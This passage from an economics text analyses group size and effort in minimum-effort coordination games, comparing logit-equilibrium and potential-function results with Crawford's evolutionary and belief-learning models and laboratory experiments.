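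With an effort cost of 1/4, for example, the limit is the highest effort for two or three players and the lowest for five or more. For a group of fifteen, it is the highest effort only if the cost is below about 0.067. McKelvey and Palfrey's way of selecting an equilibrium in the two-effort game is far stricter, requiring a cost below about 0.00006 for the same group, though the two methods agree for pairs. Both use the logit rule, so the exact threshold for a larger group depends a good deal on the other assumptions.

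### Potential and stochastic potential

The line at cn = 1 can also be found without any noise, by way of a potential function. This is a single function of all players' choices whose slope in each player's choice equals the slope of that player's own payoff. If players keep making small changes that raise their own payoffs, they also raise the potential, although nobody intends to. For the minimum-effort game, Goeree and Holt give the potential as

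V = min(e₁, …, eₙ) − c·(e₁ + … + eₙ)

To check this, suppose only one player has the lowest effort, and that player adds a unit but remains the lowest. The minimum rises by 1 and total cost rises by *c*, so both V and the player's payoff rise by 1 − *c*. If a player above the minimum adds a unit, both fall by *c*. V includes the other players' costs only so that its slope in each player's effort matches the slope of that player's payoff.

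V is highest when all efforts are equal, because any effort above the minimum adds cost and nothing else. At a common effort *e* it equals

e − nce = e(1 − nc)

This is largest at the top of the range if cn is below 1 and at the bottom if cn is above 1, which matches the limit of the logit equilibrium. For two players, the threshold is an effort cost of 1/2, the same threshold as under risk dominance. Goeree and Holt note that the two ideas agree in every symmetric game with two players and two actions.

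The potential differs from the group's total payoff because it counts the group minimum only once, although all *n* players receive it, and still subtracts every player's costs. Suppose four players with an effort cost of 1/2 all choose 10. Together they earn 20, but the potential is 10 − 20 = −10. If they all choose 0, they earn nothing and the potential is 0. Players who follow their own payoffs with small errors therefore drift toward 0, even though they would all earn more if everyone chose 10.

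To include errors of realistic size, Anderson and his coauthors add a term for the spread of choices, which gives the stochastic potential:

stochastic potential = expected potential + μ · (sum of the players' entropies)

Entropy measures how spread out a player's choices are. For a density f it is the integral of −f·ln f, and it is greatest when choices are spread evenly over the whole range. If the player instead spreads choices evenly over only half of the range, entropy falls by ln 2, or about 0.69, and this fall lowers the stochastic potential by about 0.69μ.

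In Goeree and Holt's two-player experiment, efforts ran from 110 to 170. With an effort cost of 1/4, two players who spread their choices evenly over the whole range have an expected minimum of 130 and total costs of 70, so the expected potential is 60. If they spread their choices evenly over only the upper half, the expected minimum is 150 and total costs are 77.5, so the expected potential rises by 12.5 to 72.5. At the error parameter Goeree and Holt estimated, μ = 7.4, moving to the upper half also reduces weighted entropy by 2 × 0.69 × 7.4, or about 10.3. The gain exceeds the loss, so the upper half comes out ahead, but the whole range would come out ahead if μ were above about 9.

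A third distribution maximizes the stochastic potential. It satisfies the equilibrium condition μf′ = f·((1 − F)ⁿ⁻¹ − c), so it is the logit equilibrium. When μ is near 0, the entropy term has little effect, so maximizing the stochastic potential is nearly the same as maximizing the ordinary potential. As μ grows, the entropy term dominates and the distribution approaches uniform.

### Effort when noise remains

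Experimental subjects are rarely close to these limits. The next table shows solutions to the equilibrium condition for several group sizes, using Goeree and Holt's range of 110 to 170 with an effort cost of 1/4 and μ at 7.4.

| Players | cn | Limit without noise | Average effort | Average group minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 170 | 154 | 148 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 170 | 145 | 133 |
| 4 | 1 | 125 | 138 | 123 |
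| 15 | 3.75 | 110 | 131 | 112 |
| Very large | – | 110 | 130 | 110 |

Without noise, effort drops from the top of the range to the bottom as the group passes four players. With this much noise, average effort falls gradually, mostly as the third and fourth players are added. With four players, where cn = 1, the densities at the two ends of the range are still equal, but average effort is already a little below 140, the middle of the range.

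As the group grows, average effort also stops falling well above the floor. In a very large group, someone is almost certain to choose an effort near the bottom, so the chance that all the others are above *e* is practically zero for any *e* above the floor. The marginal payoff is then −c, and the equilibrium condition reduces to μf′ = −cf. Its solution is a truncated exponential, a density proportional to exp(−c·e/μ) cut off at the ends of the range. The density falls by the same percentage with each unit of effort, no matter how many more players join. With these numbers the average is about 130, a third of the way up the range. A higher effort cost or less noise would bring it closer to the floor of 110.

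Members of a large group thus still choose efforts above the lowest level, but most of the extra effort is wasted. In a group of fifteen, the average effort is 131 and the average minimum is 112, so the average player earns about 79 after the cost of effort. If everyone had chosen 110, each would have earned 82.5. A group of fifteen does only moderately worse than a pair in average effort, but its minimum keeps almost none of the pair's gain over the lowest effort.

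### The three treatments of 1990

The model's limits match the experiments of van Huyck, Battalio and Beil well. In the large groups with an effort cost of 1/2, cn was between 7 and 8, so the limit is the lowest effort, which most subjects ended up choosing. When effort was free, cn was 0, so the limit is the highest effort, which nearly everyone chose. In pairs with a cost of 1/2, cn was 1, so the limit is 4, the middle of the scale from 1 to 7. Yi reports that the median choice in random pairs was 5 and calls the overall match surprisingly accurate.

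It is less clear whether the match holds with realistic noise. One unit of the group minimum was worth 20 cents in those experiments, so the 7.4 cents of noise that Goeree and Holt estimated corresponds to a μ of 0.37. The table gives the average effort in the logit equilibrium on the 1–7 scale, with fifteen players in the large groups and a continuous range of efforts.

| Treatment | No noise | μ = 2 cents | μ = 7.4 cents |
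|---|---|---|---|
| Large group, cost 1/2 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Large group, free effort | 7 | 6.2 | 4.4 |
| Pair, cost 1/2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The noise level barely affects the model's predictions when effort is costly, but it strongly affects the prediction when effort is free. In a group of fifteen, extra effort seldom raises the minimum, because one of the other fourteen is usually lower. The average gain from extra effort is therefore very small, even when effort is free, and under the logit rule such a small gain makes players only slightly more likely to choose one effort over another. With noise of 7.4 cents, the model predicts efforts scattered over most of the scale, but nearly all the subjects chose 7.

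This is probably because the subjects saw that 7 carried no risk and chose it without weighing how much they stood to gain. The logit rule depends only on the size of the expected gain, so it misses this kind of reasoning. The free-effort treatment therefore supports the model less than the match in the limit suggests. The contrast between large groups and random pairs does not have this problem, and it bears more directly on group size.

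The model fails more clearly for fixed pairs. Most of them reached 7, but the model predicts 4 for any pair with this cost, whether or not the partners change. It describes a single round, so it leaves out the chance to teach a partner.

### How players could arrive at the equilibrium

An equilibrium in which everyone knows the exact distribution of everyone else's errors needs some account of how people get there. Anderson, Goeree and Holt (2004), in *Noisy Directional Learning and the Logit Equilibrium*, supply one that requires much less of the players. Nobody in it calculates an equilibrium or applies the logit formula. Each player keeps adjusting effort in the direction that raises expected payoff, and moves faster where the payoff is steeper. A random shock disturbs every adjustment. In symbols, a player's effort *x* changes over a short time dt by

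dx = (marginal payoff) · dt + σ · dw

where dw is a normally distributed shock with an average of zero and σ sets its size. The shocks may come from miscalculation, curiosity, boredom or a wish to experiment.

These small movements determine how the whole distribution of efforts changes. Physicists have an equation for such processes, called the Fokker–Planck equation, which also describes a charged particle that drifts in an electric field while water molecules knock it about. For this game it is

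(change in F(e) per unit of time) = −(marginal payoff at e) · f(e) + μf′(e)

with μ equal to σ²/2. The first term on the right is the drift. Where extra effort pays, players move up past *e*, so the share of choices at or below *e* falls. The second term is the effect of the shocks, which carry players from efforts where many of them are to efforts where few are. The distribution stops changing when the two terms cancel, which means that μf′ equals f times the marginal payoff. This is the equilibrium condition from the 2001 paper. The logit formula, which that paper assumed, thus follows from a different assumption about how people adjust.

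A distribution can be at rest without being stable, like a ball balanced on a hilltop. Anderson and colleagues use the stochastic potential to show stability. They prove that in any game with a potential function, the stochastic potential never falls under this process and stops rising only at a logit equilibrium. It also has an upper limit, so behavior must settle down. If such a game has several logit equilibria, the starting distribution determines which one the players reach. The continuous minimum-effort game has only one, so players reach it from any starting distribution.

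The process also gives an idea of the path. Combining the Fokker–Planck equation with the earlier result for the whole range shows that average effort changes at the rate

(1/n − c) − μ(f(top) − f(bottom))

If players' efforts start out evenly spread, the second term is zero and average effort initially changes at the rate 1/n − c. For pairs, it rises at a rate of 1/4 when the effort cost is 1/4 and falls at the same rate when the cost is 3/4. When the cost is 1/2, it does not change, which fits the lack of a trend in the random pairs of 1990. For a group of fifteen with a cost of 1/2, it falls at a rate of 0.43. The fall slows as choices concentrate near the lowest effort, and ends when the second term balances the first.

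The model's players respond to the full distribution of others' choices rather than to the particular people they have just met. Anderson, Goeree and Holt made this assumption with random matching in mind, where an experienced player learns to react to the average. For a fixed group, they suggest a version in which players react to one another's actual choices and the equation must describe all their efforts jointly. The convergence result therefore applies less directly to the large groups studied in 1990, because those groups were fixed.

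A second limitation comes from the equilibrium's uniqueness. If players reach the same distribution of choices from any start, optimistic and pessimistic groups with the same size and effort cost should end up in the same place. In one of Goeree and Holt's sessions, however, early choices were more extreme than in the other sessions with the same effort cost, and later choices stayed lower, presumably because the players had become more pessimistic about one another. Goeree and Holt acknowledge that this kind of equilibrium model cannot capture such an effect of a group's history.

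## Crawford's evolutionary and learning models

A model with a single equilibrium cannot explain why one group stays more pessimistic than another that plays the same game. Crawford built two models of the 1990 experiments in which a group's starting point and later history matter more. The first, from 1991, borrows the idea of evolutionary stability from biology. The second, from 1995, describes people who hold different beliefs about one another and learn from the same results. The lowest effort in a large group tends to fall until their beliefs agree, and the group then stays at whatever effort it has reached.

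### Evolutionary stability in a stag hunt

The biologist John Maynard Smith defined an evolutionarily stable strategy as one that resists invasion. Suppose every member of a large population plays strategy *p*, and a small share ε then switches to some other strategy *q*. Strategy *p* is evolutionarily stable if, for every such *q* and every small enough ε,

payoff of *p* in the new mixture > payoff of *q* in the new mixture

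In biology the payoff is the number of offspring, and offspring inherit their parent's strategy. If the mutants earn less than everyone else, they become rarer and eventually disappear.

Crawford applied this definition to a stag hunt with two effort levels. A hunter who chooses effort 1 gets 1 whatever the others do. A hunter who chooses effort 2 gets 2 if everyone else in the hunt does too, and 0 otherwise. The outcome depends on who hunts together.

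In the first version, hunters meet in random pairs. If a share *r* of the population chooses effort 1, a hunter who chooses effort 2 meets a partner who does the same with probability 1 − *r*, and so earns 2(1 − *r*) on average. Effort 1 earns 1, so effort 2 spreads when *r* is below 1/2 and effort 1 spreads when *r* is above 1/2. Both all-high and all-low are stable, and which one the population reaches depends on where it starts.

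In the second version, the whole population hunts together. Effort 2 earns 2 if nobody chooses effort 1 and 0 if anyone does. In a population of a thousand with one low hunter, effort 2 earns an average of 1.998 in random pairs but nothing in the joint hunt. The low hunter earns 1 in both cases. Only low effort is stable in the joint hunt, and the population moves toward it unless every member starts with effort 2.

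High effort is still a strict Nash equilibrium in both versions. A hunter who switches from effort 2 to effort 1 in the joint hunt lowers his own payoff from 2 to 1, but he lowers everyone else's from 2 to 0. Nash equilibrium depends on how the hunter's payoff after the switch compares with his payoff before it, while evolutionary stability depends on how it compares with the others' payoffs after the switch. Crawford calls this "beggar-thy-neighbor" selection.

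The same comparison works for any number of effort levels. In a population of *N* players at a common effort, a single player who drops by one unit loses 1 − *c*, where *c* is the effort cost.

- In a game with the whole population, each of the others loses 1, because the minimum has fallen by one unit and their costs have not. This is always more than 1 − *c*, so the mutant comes out ahead.
- In random pairs, only the mutant's partner loses 1. The average loss among the *N* − 1 others is 1/(N − 1), so the mutant falls behind if 1 − *c* is greater than that.

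At the effort cost of 1/2 used in the 1990 experiments, any common effort above the lowest is stable in random pairs if the population has at least four members. The sessions were much larger, so all seven effort levels were stable in the random pairs, but only effort 1 was stable in the large groups. When effort is free, a mutant who drops a unit loses exactly as much as everyone else, so the definition of stability cannot be used to choose among effort levels. Crawford added a small chance of error to each player's choice, which makes effort 7 the only stable level in this case.

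These results match the subjects' final choices: effort 1 in large groups, effort 7 when effort was free, and no clear trend in random pairs. They also help explain why the usual refinements failed. Crawford proved that if payoffs change smoothly with the shares of the population choosing each effort, every strict equilibrium in which all players choose alike is evolutionarily stable in a large enough population. Payoffs change smoothly in random pairs, so evolutionary stability rules out none of these equilibria. In the whole-population game, however, the payoff from high effort drops suddenly as soon as one player chooses a lower effort.

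### Why evolution is only an analogy

The students in Texas chose their efforts rather than inheriting them. Crawford still considered the 1991 evolutionary analysis suggestive, because when people copy whatever has worked well, the population's choices can change in a way similar to evolution. But he gave several reasons why the analysis could not be the full explanation.

Biological mutations are involuntary, whereas players choose their efforts. Once someone has lowered the minimum, the others have good reason to follow, but it is hard to see why an intelligent player would be the first to move away from an outcome that is best for everyone. Crawford's answer is that "the beliefs that underlie" these efforts "are involuntary." A player who becomes a little more pessimistic than the rest of the group will lower his effort because that now seems best to him. Differences in belief can therefore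 start the decline that mutations start in biology.

The definition is also very sensitive to details that probably don't affect how people play. Suppose a tiny fraction of the hunters in the joint hunt could choose effort 1 without harming the rest. High effort would then become evolutionarily stable, because a few mutants could no longer reduce its payoff. Crawford expected few analysts to predict much change in subjects' behavior. High effort would still be fragile, since slightly more low choices would reduce its payoff, but the definition only classifies it as stable or unstable.

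Finally, evolutionary stability does not predict people's initial efforts. This is a serious limitation if all seven efforts are stable, but a minor one if every starting point leads to effort 1.

A calculation in the 1991 paper shows how differences in belief could have the same effect as mutations. If 14 players are above the current minimum, and each independently has a small chance *z* of moving below it in the next round, the minimum falls with probability 1 − (1 − z)¹⁴.

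| Chance that each player drops below the minimum (z) | Chance that the minimum falls |
|---|---|
| 1% | 13% |
| 2% | 25% |
| 5% | 51% |
| 8% | 69% |
| 10% | 77% |

In the large groups of treatment A, the minimum fell in 69% of the rounds when it could still fall, implying a *z* of about 8%. At the same *z*, it would fall in one round out of twelve if only one player were above the minimum.

The minimum is much harder to raise than to lower, because everyone at the minimum must increase their effort and nobody else may drop to the old level or below it. This happened once in 102 rounds of the large-group game with costly effort.

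### History in the median games

A good explanation also has to account for groups whose effort did not decline. In *Strategic Uncertainty, Equilibrium Selection, and Coordination Failure in Average Opinion Games*, Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1991) studied a similar game in which payoffs depended on the group's median effort instead of its minimum, like a faculty meeting that can start when half the members have arrived.

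Nine subjects played together, again choosing a whole number from 1 to 7. In the main treatment a subject who chose effort *x* when the median was *M* earned, in dollars,

0.1·M − 0.05·(M − x)² + 0.6

If everyone chose the same effort, the payoffs were the same as in the minimum-effort game, and every common effort was again a strict equilibrium. But one pessimist could not hurt the group, because a single low choice cannot move the median when the other eight players agree.

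First choices were cautious. Of the 54 subjects who started with this treatment, 19 chose effort 4 and 15 chose effort 5, while only 8 chose effort 7 and nobody chose 1 or 2. Over 27 runs and 195 rounds of several kinds of median game, Crawford found that the median never changed within a run, and with three minor exceptions every subject converged to it. Groups with the same payoffs stayed at the median they began with, 4 for some and 5 for others, although they would all have earned more at 7.

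There is very strong evidence that history had lasting effects in the median games, but none in the large minimum-effort groups. The first minimum was above 1 in five of the seven large-group sessions, but it still fell to 1. Both kinds of group were fairly large, with 9 members in the median groups and 14 to 16 in the minimum-effort groups. The main difference was which member's choice set the payoffs.

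A temporary change in payoffs helped two of three groups escape a poor median. Subjects played the main median game, then a version that paid nothing to anyone who missed the median, and then the main game again. The medians in the three parts were 4, 7 and 7 in one session, 5, 7 and 7 in another, and 5 throughout in the third, where 7 was the best outcome. In the minimum-effort experiments, by contrast, groups that had succeeded when effort was free stopped succeeding as soon as it became costly again, so a good precedent seems to last only when a few doubtful members cannot undo it.

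### The learning rule

Crawford published his full learning model in a 1995 article in *Econometrica*. Crawford (1997), in *Learning Dynamics, Lock-In, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games*, gives a simpler version that covers both kinds of game. Each player begins with an effort

xᵢ₀ = α₀ + ζᵢ₀

and in each later round *t* chooses

xᵢₜ = αₜ + β·yₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)·xᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + ζᵢₜ

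- yₜ₋₁ is the last group result, which is the minimum in one game and the median in the other.
- β, a number above 0 and no greater than 1, is the weight that players put on that result. The rest of the weight goes to the player's own last choice.
- α₀ is the average first choice. In later rounds, αₜ is a trend common to all players.
- ζᵢₜ is an individual shock, with an average of zero and independent of the other players' shocks.

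The shocks represent differences in players' beliefs. All players know the rules and see the same results, but each has a private theory of how the others behave and may interpret the latest result slightly differently. The size of the shocks therefore measures strategic uncertainty. It should shrink with experience, because players who have watched the same results for many rounds have less to disagree about.

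In Crawford's interpretation, a player with a β of 0.25 is choosing the effort that seems best given everything seen so far, not reacting slowly. The latest result is only part of that evidence. Two familiar learning rules are special cases. If β is always 1, players aim for the last result and ignore everything before it. If β falls over time roughly as one over the number of rounds, players give equal weight to all past rounds, a rule called fictitious play.

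Crawford set the trend to zero after the first round because a freely chosen trend would let the model match any history, including one in which all the players jump from effort 3 to effort 6 and back for no reason. Without a trend, any lasting movement must come from how players' beliefs interact with the results they observe.

The model also assumes that players ignore their own influence on the group result. This is reasonable in a group of fifteen, where one player is rarely the only one choosing the minimum, but much less so in a pair.

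### Why the minimum needs continuing disagreement to fall

If players differ in their first choices but interpret all later results in the same way, the shocks stop after the first round and the minimum never changes. Players above the minimum move part of the way down toward it, or all the way if β is 1, but never past it. A player already at the minimum stays there because the two values in the weighted average are equal.

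If three players start at efforts 7, 5 and 4 with β = 0.25, they choose 6.25, 4.75 and 4 in the next round, and about 5.7, 4.6 and 4 in the round after that. Their efforts gradually converge to 4, the initial minimum. The same reasoning holds for the median or any other rank, because no player's effort moves past the current result.

If the second player then receives a shock of −1 in the second round, that player chooses 3.75 instead of 4.75. The new minimum is 3.75, and everyone begins to move toward it. Even if no one receives another shock, the group will end up at 3.75 instead of 4. A shock of +1 would have put the second player at 5.75 and left the minimum at 4. Shocks that are equally likely to be positive or negative therefore move the minimum mostly downward, and the group does not return to the higher minimum when the disagreement ends.

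In the median game, such shocks mostly cancel. The median falls only if more players cross it from above than from below, and the reverse is just as likely. The same learning rule can therefore produce a collapse in one game and no movement in the other.

### Why larger groups have lower effort

Crawford's 1995 article proves that, with the model's parameters held fixed, adding players to a minimum-effort game shifts the whole distribution of every player's effort downward in every round. Adding players also shifts the whole distribution of effort downward in the logit equilibrium.

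The proof compares a group of *n* players with a second group that contains the same players, with the same shocks, plus one more.

1. In the first round, the original players make the same choices in both groups. The minimum of the larger group cannot be higher, because it includes all of those choices and one more.
2. In the second round, each original player puts a positive weight on the last minimum, so none of them can choose a higher effort in the larger group.
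3. The second minimum of the larger group is therefore the lowest of *n* choices that are no higher than before, plus one extra choice. It cannot be higher either. The argument then repeats for each later round.

Since this is true for every possible series of shocks, it is also true of the probabilities. The extra player follows the same rule as the others, so the result covers that player too. The proof works for shocks of any size and any rate of fading, as long as both are the same in the two groups.

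Larger groups do worse here because the *lowest* choice sets the result. If the highest choice set it, adding players would raise effort, by the same proof. Crawford found a related fragility effect, in which effort is lower when it takes fewer members to pull the result down. A meeting with a quorum of all but two members should therefore drift less toward low effort than one that needs everybody.

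### How far effort falls

The model also estimates how far the group's choices will fall. The estimate requires the expected standardized minimum, mₙ, which is the average lowest value among *n* independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is −0.56 for two draws and −1.74 for fifteen.

Let σₜ be the spread of players' efforts around their common average in round *t*, measured as a standard deviation. If their efforts are roughly normally distributed, the minimum is expected to lie mₙ·σₜ away from the average. For a group of fifteen with a spread of 1, it lies 1.74 units below. In the next round, players move a fraction β of the way toward that minimum, so average effort changes by

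β·mₙ·σₜ

Adding up these changes over all rounds gives the long-run average:

α₀ + β·mₙ·S

where *S* is the sum of the spreads in all rounds, σ₀ + σ₁ + σ₂ + … . As the spread approaches zero, the minimum and the average come together, so this is also the effort at which the group is expected to settle.

The formula agrees with the argument about shocks that stop after the first round. Without new shocks, players' efforts close a fraction β of the gap in every round, and the spreads add up to σ₀/β. The long-run average is then α₀ + mₙ·σ₀, which is the expected minimum in the first round.

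For the large groups of 1990, Crawford estimated α₀ at 5.45 and β at 0.25, and judged *S* very unlikely to be below 10. With *S* at 10, the long-run average is

5.45 − 0.25 × 1.74 × 10 = 1.10

and with any larger *S* it would be lower still. Since effort could not go below 1, the model predicts an almost complete collapse in groups that started with an average above 5.

Disagreement in the first round explains part of this fall. First choices in treatment A had a standard deviation of about 1.5. With β at 0.25, that accounts for about 6 of the 10 units of *S* and would bring the group down to about 2.8. The rest of the fall, from 2.8 to 1.1, would have to come from new disagreement in later rounds. This split is approximate, partly because subjects could not choose above 7, so the observed choices understate the spread in beliefs.

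The next table repeats the calculation for smaller groups. This hypothetical version keeps α₀ at 5.45 and β at 0.25 for every group size and changes only mₙ. The second-to-last column shows what would happen if players' beliefs converged twice as fast, and the last column uses an *S* of 10.

| Players | mₙ | Long-run effort if S = 5 | Long-run effort if S = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.56 | 4.7 | 4.0 |
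| 3 | −0.85 | 4.4 | 3.3 |
| 5 | −1.16 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| 10 | −1.54 | 3.5 | 1.6 |
| 15 | −1.74 | 3.3 | 1.1 |

Each extra player lowers long-run effort by less than the one before. With *S* at 10, going from two players to five lowers it by about 1.5 units, while going from ten to fifteen lowers it by 0.5. There is no threshold at which a group suddenly fails. How quickly players come to agree matters as much as their number, since a group of fifteen with an *S* of 5 does better than a group of five with an *S* of 10.

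The figures are least believable for the smallest groups. Like the logit equilibrium, the formula leaves out players' attempts to teach their partners, so it gives 4.0 for pairs, although most of the fixed pairs in 1990 reached effort 7.

*S* may also have no limit. If the spread shrinks in proportion to 1/*t*, for instance, beliefs eventually converge, but the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows forever. Average effort then keeps drifting down, ever more slowly, until it reaches the lowest level. A group can settle above that level only if the spread shrinks faster than 1/*t*.

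### Random pairs as a median game

The random pairs of 1990 need separate treatment because their members did not face the minimum of one fixed group. A player with a random partner gains from slightly more effort only if the partner's effort is higher, but the extra effort costs *c* per unit either way. The best effort is therefore the level that a share *c* of the population exceeds, which is the population median when *c* is 1/2.

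Crawford therefore treats random pairing as a kind of median game. The expected value of a standardized median is zero, so the model predicts that efforts will stay around their starting average, which he estimated at 4.30, without drifting. The model also explains why the random pairs converged so slowly. Subjects in the median games saw the exact median after each round, while those in random pairs saw only the lower effort in their own pair, which was a very noisy signal of the whole population's efforts.

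On this account, random pairs and large groups differ mostly because a different rank of the population's efforts determines the best reply. Crawford acknowledges that this is "really" a change in group size. The experiment changed the rank and the group size together, so it does not isolate the effect of *n* in the formula above.

### How the estimates compare with the experiments

Effort can take any value in the model, but the subjects had to choose whole numbers, so Crawford treated each choice as the model's value rounded to the nearest number on the scale. He estimated the parameters separately for each treatment. As one would expect if people learn, he found that strategic uncertainty was high at first and then fell toward zero. With one exception, it fell quickly enough for groups to settle on a single effort.

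He then used the estimated model to simulate the experiments many times, and the simulated paths and final outcomes closely resembled the real ones. Crawford (2013), in *Behavioral Economics*, reports that the large minimum-effort group collapsed in all 500 simulated runs and in all nine laboratory runs. For the median games, the simulations suggest that the real results exaggerated the influence of history. The final median always equaled the first in the 12 real runs, but in the simulations the first median accounted for only 46% to 81% of the variance in the final median, depending on the payoffs.

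The model fits well, but this is not an advance prediction, because Crawford estimated its parameters from each treatment's own data. The model can forecast behavior in a group of a new size only if α₀, β and the shocks stay about the same, and theory cannot guarantee that. Crawford points out that players could expect effort 7 whenever the number of players is even and effort 1 whenever it is odd. Such expectations would show poor judgment about how people behave, but they would not be irrational, since they would be correct if everyone held them.

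The estimated average first choice was 5.45 in the large groups and 4.30 in the random pairs, yet the large groups finished lower. Initial pessimism cannot explain their failure, but the difference in drift can. This comparison of starting points is rough because of the order of the treatments and the small number of runs with random pairs.

The lower limit on effort also makes *S* hard to estimate in treatment A, where it matters most. By the tenth round, most subjects in that treatment chose effort 1. Someone who would have gone lower makes the same choice as someone who is content with 1, so we can learn little from these choices about how much the players still disagreed. It is therefore safer to say that *S* is at least 10 than to give a precise figure. The simple formula ignores the limit, so it gives efforts below 1 when *S* is large enough.

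In reinforcement learning models, players repeat choices that paid well and ignore what other choices would have paid. Crawford found that such models adjust about ten times too slowly for these experiments. A model by Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho gives unchosen options some weight, but less than the chosen one. It fits somewhat better than a model based purely on beliefs. The subjects seem to have understood what they should have done in the previous round, even if they did not weigh it quite as heavily as what they earned.

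### Reversing the drift

If the drift depends on which member sets the result, moving that position above the middle should make effort rise. A 1993 experiment by Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil comes close to testing this. In every round, 18 subjects bid for nine places in a median game. All eight groups bid the price up to a level they could earn back only at effort 7, and then reached effort 7 within three to five rounds. In the same game without an auction, all six groups had settled on a worse outcome.

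Crawford and Bruno Broseta extended the learning model to games in which people first bid for the right to play. People who expect high effort will pay more to play, so the auction selects the nine most optimistic of the 18. The median of those nine is the fifth highest of all 18, well above the middle, and beliefs drift upward toward it. In the model, about half of the improvement comes from this drift. The other half comes from what players infer from the price, since nobody would pay so much without expecting to coordinate on high effort.

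Under the model's assumptions, the same arithmetic suggests that an auction would remove nearly all of the downward drift in a minimum-effort game without making the group smaller. If the auction selects the nine most optimistic of 18 people, the lowest of those nine is the ninth highest of the 18, which is almost exactly the middle of the population.

### Two kinds of noise

Crawford's model and the logit equilibrium both explain the group-size effect by adding randomness to a game that has none. In the logit equilibrium, the randomness comes from errors players make in acting on correct beliefs about how others behave. In Crawford's model, it comes from differences in players' beliefs, and each player does what seems best given their own.

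Logit errors also persist, so players in the same group keep choosing different efforts however long they play. The logit model also predicts the same distribution of choices for every group with the same size and effort cost. In Crawford's model the shocks fade, so the members of a group end up choosing the same effort, though groups with identical rules may settle on different efforts. The final rounds of the median games look much more like Crawford's model. The large minimum-effort groups distinguish the two models less well, because nearly everyone also chooses an effort close to 1 in a logit equilibrium with little noise.

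Crawford objects that an equilibrium of a game with persistent errors can match the result of a history-dependent process "only by coincidence." This seems too strong a criticism of Anderson, Goeree and Holt, whose later model of noisy adjustment describes a learning process that leads to the logit equilibrium because its shocks never shrink. The two theories therefore differ mostly on the empirical question of whether disagreement and error die out before the group has drifted all the way to that equilibrium. The median games don't settle the dispute either, because a logit model might also allow several outcomes there. Crawford notes that the logit equilibrium does not seem to be unique for every rank that could set the group's result.

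The two models differ more clearly on the effort cost. In the logit equilibrium, a higher effort cost lowers effort in a group of any size, because players are less likely to make errors that lower their payoff more. In Crawford's model, the size of the shocks does not depend on how much an error lowers a player's payoff. In a large group, the best reply to a known minimum is to match it for any *c* between 0 and 1, so the effort cost does not appear in the drift. It can have an effect only through the estimated parameters, for instance if players start lower when the effort cost is higher.

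In random pairs, the effort cost *c* does matter, because a player's best effort is the level that a share *c* of the population exceeds. Players aim for the 75th percentile when the cost is 1/4, so effort should drift up, and for the 25th when it is 3/4, so effort should drift down. The direction changes at a cost of 1/2, the same as in the logit equilibrium for two players.

The theories also make different predictions about whether a failed group can recover. In the continuous logit model, a large group that has fallen to low effort should return to higher effort if most of its members leave, because the equilibrium depends only on the current size, cost and noise. In Crawford's model, a group whose members all expect effort 1 has no reason to change when it becomes smaller. Behavior in the 1990 experiment matched neither prediction exactly. When the experimenters divided the failed large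 groups into random pairs, 37% of subjects immediately chose 7, although most of them had just been choosing 1. They seem to have treated the smaller group as a new game. The learning model can fit this only with a new α₀, which the theory does not determine.

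## Which payoffs and which kinds of error produce a group-size effect

The logit equilibrium and Crawford's learning model both predict lower effort in larger groups, but noise alone does not produce this result. The logit prediction also depends on how much players lose when they exceed the group's minimum. If that loss grows with the square of the excess, nearly all choices gather at the highest effort as the noise vanishes, regardless of group size. The kind of error matters too. If players make mistakes that lose them a lot as often as mistakes that lose them little, groups of almost any size end up at the lowest effort, whatever the effort cost.

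### Squared costs of mismatch

So far, a player who exceeds the minimum has lost *c* for every unit of wasted effort. The 1999 paper on order statistic games, whose journal version Yi published in 2003, uses a squared loss instead. A player who chooses effort *x* when the group minimum is *M* receives

a·M − b·(x − M)²

plus a constant. Here *a* is the value of one more unit of the minimum, and *b* sets the size of the penalty. The main median game of 1991 had the same formula with the median in place of the minimum, with *a* at 10 cents and *b* at 5 cents.

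At these values, a player who exceeds the minimum by a whole unit loses 5 cents, half the value of raising the minimum by a unit. Exceeding it by a tenth of a unit costs only 0.05 cents, while raising the minimum by a tenth is worth 1 cent. A small step upward therefore risks little relative to its possible gain. With linear costs, the ratio of possible gain to possible loss is the same for a step of any size.

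Yi proved that, with squared costs and *a* above zero, the logit equilibrium approaches the highest effort as the noise vanishes. This holds for any finite number of players, and for the median or any other rank as well as the minimum. We can see why for the minimum by adding up the equilibrium condition over the whole range of efforts, as before:

μ(f(top) − f(bottom)) = a/n − 2b·(average effort − average minimum)

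As in the linear case, the first term is the average gain from a little extra effort. The second is its average cost, which is proportional to how far players already exceed the minimum. As the noise vanishes, choices gather at a single effort level and this excess shrinks toward zero, while a/n stays the same. The right-hand side is then positive, so the density at the top must grow without limit as μ approaches 0. With linear costs, the constant *c* replaces the shrinking term, and the result depends on *n*.

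Yi's result applies in the limit, which leaves open what happens at realistic levels of noise. With the noise held fixed, adding a player still lowers the minimum effort that the others can expect. Extra effort is then less likely to raise the minimum, so everyone has less reason to choose high effort.

The equation also implies that the limit describes a large group well only when noise is very low. Choices are denser at the top of the effort range than at the bottom only if average effort is within a/(2bn) of the average minimum. With the 1991 payoffs, that is half a unit for a pair but one-fifteenth of a unit for a group of fifteen. By a rough calculation, a pair meets the condition when μ is below about 7 cents, and a group of fifteen meets it only when μ is below a tenth of a cent.

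With the error parameter of 7.4 cents that Goeree and Holt estimated, the equilibrium condition gives an average effort of about 3.4 in a pair and 1.7 in a group of fifteen, on a scale from 1 to 7. As the error parameter approaches zero, both averages approach 7. Squared costs remove the group-size effect only when players are extremely precise.

### The effort scale

A coarse scale of efforts takes away the small, nearly free steps on which Yi's result depends. Suppose that the members of a group are choosing between two adjacent efforts a distance *d* apart. A player who chooses the higher one gains a·d if all the others do so too, and loses b·d² if anyone does not. The higher effort is the better choice only if the chance that all the others choose it is greater than

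b·d / (a + b·d)

With a linear penalty of *b* per unit, the possible loss is b·d, so *d* drops out of the condition and the required chance is b/(a + b) on any scale. The next table shows the squared case with *a* at 10 cents and *b* at 5 cents.

| Distance between efforts | Required chance that all others choose the higher effort | Required reliability of each player in a group of fifteen |
|---|---|---|
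| 1 | 33% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 89% |
| 0.1 | 4.8% | 80% |
| 0.06 | 2.9% | 78% |
| 0.01 | 0.5% | 68% |

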